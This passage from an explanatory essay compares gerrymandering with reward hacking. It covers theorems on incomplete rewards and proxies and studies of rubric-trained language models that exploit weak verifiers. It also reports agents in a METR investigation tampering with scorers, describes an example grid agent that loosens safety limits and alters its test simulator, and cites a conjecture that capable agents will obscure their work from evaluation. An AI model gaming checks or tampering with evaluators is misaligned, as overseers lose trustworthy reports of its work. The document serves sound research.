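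More criteria help here if the weights are right. Rewarding three attributes equally gives a utility of 17.3, and rewarding all four equally gives 20. But if the designers add diversity, which they do want, to revenue and engagement and give it ten times the weight of either, nearly all the resources go to diversity. Utility then ends at 11.9, below the 14.1 from rewarding only two attributes.

### How far utility can fall

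In this example, an optimizer that uses all its resources cannot push utility below 10, because no attribute can go below zero. The second theorem covers cases where the lower limits on attributes are much lower. It assumes that for each utility level u, the set of possible states that people value at u or more is compact, which here means roughly that every attribute is bounded within that set. Then for any u, however low, and any increasing reward that omits an attribute, maximizing the reward by any method will leave utility at u or below if the lower limit on an omitted attribute is low enough.

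To see why, consider the set of possible states that people value at u or more. Since the set is compact, one of its members has the highest reward. From that state, the optimizer can lower an omitted attribute a little, if the floor allows it, and raise a rewarded one. The new state has a higher reward than anything in the set, so it lies outside the set, which means people value it at less than u. An optimizer that keeps raising the reward will therefore leave the set.

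The converse also holds. If one of the sets is not compact, an attribute can rise or fall without limit while people still value the state at u or more. For this case, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete reward and a path along which the reward reaches its maximum while utility keeps returning to at least u.

Suppose an outcome has two attributes, x and y, whose sum can be at most 0, and people's utility is (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−y)), so each further gain in an attribute adds less utility and each further loss removes more. People are best off at (0, 0), where utility is 0. If the designer rewards only x, the optimizer lowers y as far as it can to make room for more x. Utility ends at −1.1 if the lowest possible y is −1, at −18.1 if it is −3, and at −146.4 if it is −5.

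If utility were simply x + y, each unit taken from y would add an equally valuable unit of x, and utility would stay at 0 no matter how far the optimizer went. The unlimited loss depends on the trades getting steadily worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, this happens if the value of one more unit of each attribute, relative to the resources needed to produce it, falls towards zero as the attribute grows. That is plausible for many things people want, but not for all of them.

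### Where the theorems do not apply

Both theorems apply only when the attributes compete for resources. If a language model can correct its spelling without putting less effort into getting facts right, a reward for spelling doesn't push accuracy to its minimum. The reward doesn't protect accuracy either, but neither theorem implies that accuracy will fall.

Well-chosen minimums also limit the damage. If the designers in the four-attribute case require diversity and well-being to stay at 4 or above, the optimizer leaves those two at 4 and raises the other two to about 5.8. Utility is then 19.7, close to the maximum, even though the reward still omits both diversity and well-being. This is a good argument for combining rewards with minimums. But the designers must be able to tell when either attribute has fallen below 4, and they left both out of the reward because they were hard to measure.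 Checking a minimum may be easier than scoring an attribute across its whole range.

A stricter version holds every omitted attribute at its present level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in reward is then an equal gain in utility, provided the reward assigns the named attributes the value people would with the omitted ones at those levels. They also acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The restriction can also block improvement. At (1, 1, 7, 7), all the resources are in use, so an optimizer that can't change diversity or well-being leaves utility at 16. Designers can also revise the reward as they watch the results.

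### Paying for the part of a job that can be measured

Economists had studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and a teacher who earns more for the former may neglect the latter. For two tasks of which only the first can be measured, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

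α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder one task becomes as the teacher does more of the other. The teacher's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the amount of noise in the test scores.

Suppose the tests have no noise, both kinds of teaching are worth 1, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. The best bonus is then 0.5, half the value of the skills it pays for, because the bonus would displace some of the other teaching. If the tasks compete more strongly, the formula can give a negative bonus. If the tasks make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

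Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can measure how fast a building contractor works but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and can shift effort freely between speed and detail. Any bonus for speed would draw all the contractor's effort into speed, so the homeowner does better paying a fixed wage.

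A developer could do something similar by leaving an easily measured quality out of the reward and relying on what the model has already learned. This works only if the model does decent work on that quality without a reward, just as the fixed wage works only if the contractor will work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that employers restrict the activities that compete with the unmeasured work, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

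### The same trade-off inside a trained model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this analysis to AI. An answer has N qualities, the evaluator covers K of them, and the model has a limited amount of effort to divide among them all. The model behaves as if a measured quality had the weight

λr + (1 − λ)w

and an unmeasured one had the weight (1 − λ)w. Here w is the quality's true importance, r is its weight in the reward, and λ is the degree to which the reward, and not the developers' real objective, drives the model's behaviour. Wang and Huang don't claim that a model literally computes these weights, only that they can describe what it does.

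Suppose an answer has two equally important qualities, and each improves with the square root of the effort that goes into it. The best division of effort is half and half. If the evaluator measures only one quality, gives it the correct weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for the measured quality and 0.5 for the unmeasured one. The model puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality. As λ approaches 1, the unmeasured quality gets almost no effort.

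Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities get too little effort whenever λ is above zero. They also state that a measured quality gets too much effort if its reward weight exceeds its true weight, and too little if its reward weight is lower. This second claim isn't true in general. In the example, the measured quality has the correct weight and still gets 80% of the effort, and it would get 76% if its weight were only 0.8. Effort depends on how the weights compare with one another, so a model can put too much effort into one criterion simply because others are missing from the list.

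The loss is smaller when qualities improve together. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, a reward for accuracy will also produce some coherence. Wang and Huang accept this but argue that some distortion remains.

They expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs checking. If every tool and every pair must be checked, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. An evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools would therefore cover a shrinking share of them. The loss could still be modest if most interactions matter little.

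### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues ask whether an imperfect proxy for the true reward, such as one that leaves something out, can ever be completely safe. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable, although it may still give equal scores to policies with different expected true rewards.

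Skalse and colleagues prove that when the model can adopt any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. For example, suppose actions A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy gives 1 to A and 0 to the others. The proxy never reverses the true order of the three actions, but it can reverse the order of policies that mix them. Always choosing B has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. Choosing A 10% of the time and C otherwise has an expected proxy value of 0.1 and an expected true value of 0.2. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

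The theorem still holds for nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies alone. With a finite list of policies, however, an imperfect but useful proxy that nobody can hack always exists. The theorem is more relevant to language models, which usually choose their words with some randomness, and the finite result is more relevant to mapmakers, who choose a single plan from a finite, if enormous, set.

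Even so, an unhackable score would not necessarily protect a state. All ten plans for the nine-precinct grid have the same Polsby-Popper score, so the score is unhackable by definition because no change of plan can raise it. The mapmaker can still decide who wins by choosing among the plans. A score that meets Skalse and colleagues' definition protects against someone who pursues the proxy, but not against someone who meets the proxy and then chooses among equally scored options for another purpose.

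The definition is also very strict, since any conflict at all makes a proxy hackable, even one that would never come up in training. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank that behaviour too low.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition of hacking than Skalse and colleagues do, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before this round of training. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In the four-attribute case, a fall from 16 to 14.1 would count as hacking. If the system had started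 at a utility of 12, ending at 14.1 would count as an improvement, even though stopping earlier could have brought 20.

### Errors at the extremes

A proxy can also fail without omitting anything in particular, if it equals the goal plus some error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large values of the goal. If large errors are common enough, the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the highest scorers, and further optimization is useless. If they are more common still, the correlation can turn negative, and further optimization then does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that the outcome also depends heavily on whether the error tends to be large when the goal is large or when it is small.

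Another reason to use several proxies is that if each one measures the same goal with its own errors, an average should cancel some of those errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* leaves open how best to combine them, while *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* cites experiments in which merging several learned reward models reduced hacking. Averaging can't cancel an error that all the proxies share. Utah's two symmetry metrics failed in the same way when one party was far ahead, and a third metric of that kind would probably have failed too.

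### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information a designer would need to supply for a fixed objective to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes, and they prove that

bits of information ≥ D / p

D reflects how many bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome. The designer can't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to achieve, and p is the highest probability that any single outcome has of being achievable. If p is small, the designer has to identify many safe outcomes to be reasonably sure that the agent can achieve at least one.

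The bound depends heavily on the numbers. In a simplified version of Marklund and colleagues' model, suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being within reach, and the designer wants at least a 50% chance of a safe result. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues consider much harder cases. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

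Their theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a strong assumption, because people and models routinely generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value and argue that the required information can remain enormous. But they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable, which removes much of the benefit of generalizing. The theorem gives good reason not to expect a short list of outcomes to be safe under unlimited optimization, but it is weaker evidence about how long the list would have to be in practice.

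Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for reducing power cuts and for writing code that passes simulated safety tests. It reduces power cuts by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and it passes the tests by changing the simulator. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but according to the paper, nobody can list all the possible tricks in advance.

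More encouragingly, they also prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing some proxy by a limited amount does better than the starting point, even if the designer can supply only a little information. In the four-attribute case, that would mean stopping near (5, 5, 5, 5).

### Whether a model needs an aim of its own

In the recommendation example, diversity of content falls because it competes with revenue and engagement for the same resources, not because anyone wants it to fall. A trained model can therefore produce the result a hostile mapmaker would want, even if it has no goal beyond a higher score, or no goal at all.

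Redistricting and AI training differ when two options meet the listed criteria equally well. A mapmaker choosing between two lawful plans takes the one that helps their party. When two answers get the same reward, the training algorithm favours neither, so the result depends on chance and on what the model tended to do before. This is closer to drawing a plan without looking at votes, which may still favour one party because of where people live.

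Map drafters and AI models also differ in how they respond when the criteria change. Ohio's drafters kept producing plans that favoured the same party while the court tightened its test. If a developer changes the reward and trains the model again, its behaviour shifts towards what the new reward favours, which may be better or worse than before.

Some recent behaviour looks more deliberate than ordinary overoptimization like the racing agent's circling. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation for the AI evaluation organisation METR. It reports that agents that attacked another company's systems were most often trying to learn how a scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it, but that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

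One reading is that this is still overoptimization by more capable systems. Training reinforced whatever raised the score, and knowing how the scorer works helps raise it. On this reading, the agents need no aim beyond the task's score, and better criteria should lead to better behaviour.

On the other reading, AI agents are more like mapmakers. An agent that studies its evaluator can do just enough to pass the checks and otherwise do what it likes. It may want only a high score, but that still differs from what the developers want, and the agent may pursue it against their wishes. Publishing detailed criteria would then help the agent, as the announced cutoffs helped Ohio's drafters. One way to tell the two readings apart would be to change the criteria and see whether the agent's behaviour follows the new ones or keeps serving the same purpose.

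Neither reading can be ruled out yet. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a trained model doesn't perfectly satisfy even the objective its developers trained it on. It could therefore, in principle, end up with an aim that nobody rewarded. Many models stop learning before release and no longer explicitly optimize anything, but Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models might still act as if they did. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to investigate which "motives" drive serious incidents and how training produced those motives.

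Wang and Huang conjecture that agents above some level of ability will start putting effort into making their work harder to evaluate, because they will gain more from that than from improving the work. They have only a partial proof. Utah's legislators did something similar when they wrote a test to suit their map.

The formal models also require a single true objective against which to measure the loss, and redistricting has none. People can agree on every measurement of a plan, such as the one with 98 Democratic seats in Pennsylvania, and still disagree about whether it is fair. AI developers face similar disagreements about what makes a good answer, but a company can decide what it wants from its own product, while a state has to settle what counts as fair among parties that stand to win or lose seats.

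## How models trained on a checklist satisfy it while their answers get worse

A bad map can pass review because the reviewer applies a rule wrongly, for example by miscounting split counties, or because the rules, though applied correctly, leave out something important. Both problems can also occur when a developer trains a language model on a rubric, and experiments from 2026 measure them separately.

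### From a checklist to a reward

Rubric training starts with a set of prompts and a checklist for each one. In the medical data released with *Rubrics as Rewards*, one prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast could harm him. A language model turned that answer into seven weighted criteria.

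During training, the policy answers the prompt without seeing the rubric, and the verifier gives a yes or no for each criterion. A common formula for the reward is

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of penalties avoided) / total weight

Suppose one answer recommends, in a single sentence, about 150 mEq over four hours because faster correction is risky. Another restates the patient's blood values, works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq.

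| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for a full correction | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose for safety | 3 | 0 | 0 or 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mentions that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 2 | 0 | 0 |
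| Penalty: leaves out the risk of correcting too fast | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 10 | 8 or 11 |

With a strict verifier, the short answer gets a reward of 0.43 and the long one 0.35. But the fourth criterion has two parts, and the long answer meets only the first. If the verifier counts the whole criterion as met anyway, the long answer gets 0.48, so the riskier advice receives the higher reward.

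The training algorithm then compares answers to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which most of these experiments use, the model being trained writes several answers, often 16. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. A criterion that every answer in the group meets therefore has no effect on which ones the algorithm favours.

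### Gains from rubric training

Rubric training has improved models, including on tests that don't use a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. It compared rubrics with a simpler reward, in which a judge model gives each answer one score from 1 to 10. The best rubric version did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. (That version showed the judge the whole checklist and asked for one score, without adding up separate verdicts.)

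GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the HealthBench test, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from that judge's mistakes. This problem doesn't affect the GPQA gain, because those questions have an answer key.

A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each prompt. In a smaller HealthBench experiment, models trained on doctors' rubrics scored 34.8%. Those trained on machine-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the model writing the rubric had a good reference answer, and 32.0% if it did not. Rubrics also helped judge models of every size pick the better of two answers, and helped small judges most.

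*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that training on checklists helped with everyday requests. For each of 130,000 real user instructions, a model looked at answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. The same model scored new answers on each item, with small programs handling exact checks such as counting letters. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This was the only training method in the comparison that improved results on all five benchmarks. Training with a leading reward model (a model trained to give answers an overall score) produced a much larger gain on one benchmark but made Qwen worse at following precise instructions.

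Checklists may suit such requests because users have already stated much of what they want. Someone asking for medical advice usually hasn't said what a good answer must contain or avoid. Even with everyday requests, early versions of the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a criterion against off-topic material to every checklist.

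### When the verifier gives credit by mistake

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI separated the two ways rubric training can fail. Three of the researchers also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models.

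In both medicine and science, one training run used a weak verifier and another used a strong one. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both.

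Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected new answers to 300 test prompts. They looked only at criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

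The 65% applies only to new credits late in training. Some increase is expected, because once a model has learned the criteria it can really meet, more of the remaining new credits will be mistakes. But the weak verifier's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. The model therefore learned something useful from the weak verifier, but the verifier's score didn't show when to stop training.

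HealthBench scores, which another model assigned, followed the same pattern. With the weak verifier, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, they reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. When the researchers repeated the weak-verifier medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel gave the larger models higher scores.

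Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 mistaken credits by type. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as in the bicarbonate example. In another 35%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but did not make the specific claim required. The grading instructions already required the verifier to answer no if any part of a criterion was missing, so clearer instructions might not help much. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, split among the three types in nearly the same proportions.

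Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern when training Qwen3-8B, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. On difficult HealthBench prompts, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

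Both studies rely on a stronger judge that may have faults of its own. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known fault to the reward, a bonus for answers with an irrelevant feature such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. A model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. This is good evidence that a verifier's fault can itself make answers worse. In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bonus, possibly because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

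A panel of frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. As long as this gap shrinks, the policy is learning to do without the rubric what it can already do with it. In every run, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

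In the same test, the untrained model earned a panel reward of 0.75 when given the medical rubric, about twice the highest score the weak-verifier run reached without the rubric. The model could already score well when it had the criteria, and much of what it had to learn in training was which details the rubric required.

### Good rubric scores and worse answers

A perfect verifier would not help if the rubric left out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the base model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they were not.

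The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Overall quality fell more than twice as much after training with the weak verifier as it did with the strong one. The science model trained with the strong verifier came closest to matching its base model, but it won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

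However, the judges without the rubric also had criteria. Their instructions listed the five qualities in the table and required them to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer that rubric training produces.

The scale for factual correctness also counted errors regardless of how many claims the answer made. An answer with one or two minor errors scored 5, and one with five or more scored 1. If one answer has 2 errors in 20 claims and another has 5 errors in 50, the second scores much lower even though 10% of the claims in each are wrong. In the researchers' data, answers that included more of what the rubric asked for tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Five false claims may well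 be worse for a patient than two, but the lower rating doesn't mean the individual claims were less reliable.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with the same base model and judging instructions but a different verifier. The standard rubric-trained model beat the base model on only 3.1% of prompts, and its answers averaged 9,195 characters, up from 2,432.

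Their results also show how much the judging instructions matter. One alternative reward they tested produced a model that beat the base on 20.7% of prompts under these instructions and on 88.6% under another set. They did not report how the standard model performed under the second set. Their 3.1% therefore confirms the earlier result under the same instructions, but it does not show how strongly other judges, or patients, would prefer the base model.

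*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides stronger confirmation, because it used criteria written by doctors and kept out of training. It trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B three times with different random seeds. The average score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the average on a separate set of doctors' criteria, about whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which requires that advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

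AI did the grading in that study, as in the others. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel of graders against medical and science experts, and it agreed with them on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. This supports the findings about criteria wrongly credited as met more than those about overall quality, because the experts did not rate overall quality.

### Why rubrics leave out faults

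Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and criteria that fit neither group carried 1.1%.

The imbalance arises because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might be false, misleading, padded or overconfident. The unlisted qualities can then suffer the kind of neglect that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe, because an answer can cover more of the listed facts by becoming longer and less focused.

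After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria that required it to include something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of those that required it to avoid something, down slightly from 51.6%. It improved most on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add those to almost any medical answer. Its score on specific factual claims, which had about half of the total weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

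These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They also report a smaller drop in overall quality on HealthBench prompts (0.24 points), where penalties make up 22.5% of the weight. But they trained the model on RubricHub's criteria, so HealthBench's better balance can't explain the smaller drop.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the incentive more directly by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases before any training and recalculating the reward. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so smaller changes could be noise. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore gain reward by mentioning more items,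 with almost no penalty for dangerous or incomplete advice.

Too little weight on faults does not seem to be the only problem. When Ryu and colleagues increased that weight, the model's win rate against its base rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, raised it only from 3.1% to 4.3%, though on HealthBench prompts the same change raised it from 7.1% to 18.5%. *Rubrics as Rewards* had found earlier that removing its criteria about common errors left the HealthBench score unchanged. It suggested that such criteria are hard to write well because the writer has to anticipate what the model will get wrong.

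Another likely reason is that a yes-or-no penalty has a threshold, like Ohio's test for districts. An answer fails "every claim is correct" at its first error, so a tenth error doesn't increase the penalty. Ryu and colleagues got much better results by checking each sentence. A sentence passed if it was factually correct and contributed enough to meeting the rubric without repeating other sentences. The reward depended on both the share of sentences that passed and the share of the rubric the answer covered.

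The model trained with the new reward beat its base on 68.0% of medical prompts, with answers averaging 3,533 characters. Coverage was 22.6% for the base model, 35.7% after standard rubric training and 32.5% with the new reward, so most of the gain remained. These results support the view that standard rubrics penalize faults too little, but the penalty seems to need to grow with the amount of bad content. Some of the improvement may reflect the judges' instructions, which also covered errors and padding. The new reward also combines its parts differently, which can have its own effect.

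### Subjects where trained models did better

Rubric training makes answers worse in some subjects but not all. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a separate model for each of four subjects and had two judges, working without a rubric, compare each model's answers with the untrained model's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
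|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained model's writing, and both tended to prefer its dialogue. The study does not establish why writing improved, but suggests that models trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of tacking it on. In science the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions, which is a good reason not to rely on a single AI judge to assess overall quality.

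The effect was milder on multiple-choice tests than in the judges' preferences. The science model's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 41.1 to 44.7, and a larger, eight-billion-parameter version's score rose from 42.9 to 49.8. On a medical exam, the smaller medical model's score fell from 65.2 to 62.6, while the larger one's stayed at about 69. At least for the larger medical model, training seems to have changed its answers to patients more than its medical knowledge.

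Training on a rubric does not always make answers longer. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric reward, and with all three, answers stayed at about 2,000 to 2,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) throughout training. In medicine, length is only part of the problem. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the limit on response length, answers became 42% shorter but scored only slightly higher on the doctors' separate criteria (27.1, compared with 26.0 for the longer answers).

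The evidence on larger models is thinner. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once per setting. The later study with three seeds makes it less likely that their medical result was a fluke, but its largest model had eight billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues used their 14- and 32-billion-parameter models to study mistaken credits, not to test whether a good verifier with an incomplete rubric makes answers worse.

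## How the rule for combining criteria changes what can be exploited

A developer can change what training rewards without changing any criterion on a checklist, because the reward also depends on how the verdicts on the criteria are combined into one number. Each way of combining them lets a model sacrifice different things.

Suppose someone writes that they have crushing chest pain, and the rubric for the reply has four yes-or-no criteria. Telling the person to call an ambulance is worth 4 points. Listing possible causes, describing hospital tests and giving advice on heart health are worth 2 points each. The table shows the reward for four replies under three rules. Under the last rule, the reward is the weighted sum if the reply tells the person to call an ambulance, and zero if it doesn't.

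| Reply | Weighted sum | All must hold | Ambulance first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only says to call an ambulance | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Does the other three things | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Says to call and lists causes | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Does all four | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Weighted sums

The second reply gets a higher weighted sum than the first, although it leaves out the only urgent advice. Giving the ambulance criterion more weight would fix this, but only if it were worth more than 6 points, which is more than all the other criteria combined. In a rubric with three essential criteria and 27 optional ones worth a point each, every essential criterion would need to be worth more than 27 points.

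*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried a milder version in its medical experiment. It tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. The trained model scored 25.3 on the doctors' separate criteria, compared with 26.0 under the original weights. Much larger weights might still work, because tripling is far too little to make each critical criterion outweigh all the optional ones combined.

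A criterion's stated weight may also differ from its actual influence on the reward. Many judge models give a graded score, such as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain Δ as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. A criterion with weight w then affects the expected reward in proportion to wΔ. If two criteria have equal weights but gains of 20 and 5, the first counts four times as much, only because the judge's scores differ more between answers that meet it and answers that don't.

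The obvious fix of rescaling the scores so that every gain is equal made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the correct labels. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies that criterion's noise. Limiting extreme scores worked better than any other method they compared.

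A sum also doesn't show which criteria an answer met. The second and third replies in the table, for example, both get 0.6. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from exam scoring that treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality. Training with this method gave an average score across four datasets 1.7 points higher than standard training did. But the method assumes that all the criteria reflect the same quality, and whether a reply gives advice about heart health is weak evidence of whether it handles an emergency well.

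### Requiring every criterion to hold

If a reply gets a reward only when it meets all four criteria, nothing can make up for leaving out the ambulance. Districting thresholds work the same way, since a plan with unequal populations can't pass by splitting fewer counties.

This rule, a conjunction, also changes how much the expected reward rises when a model improves on each criterion. Suppose a model meets each of the three easy criteria 90% of the time and the ambulance criterion 20% of the time, all independently. Under the weighted sum, a ten-percentage-point improvement adds 0.04 to the expected reward if it is on the ambulance criterion and 0.02 if it is on an easy one. Under the conjunction, the gains are 0.073 and 0.016, so improving on the ambulance criterion adds 4.5 times as much as improving on an easy one, up from twice as much.

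If an answer must meet every criterion to earn a reward, most answers receive no reward. A model that meets each of 30 criteria 90% of the time, independently, meets all of them in only about 4% of its answers. With eight answers per prompt, all eight fail about 71% of the time. Those prompts provide no training signal, because the training algorithm compares answers within a group.

Verifier errors also compound when an answer must pass every criterion. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria an answer meets, a perfect answer passes all 30 only 21% of the time. Like Ohio's 50% cutoff, this rule provides no incentive to do more than the minimum.

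### The same criteria in groups

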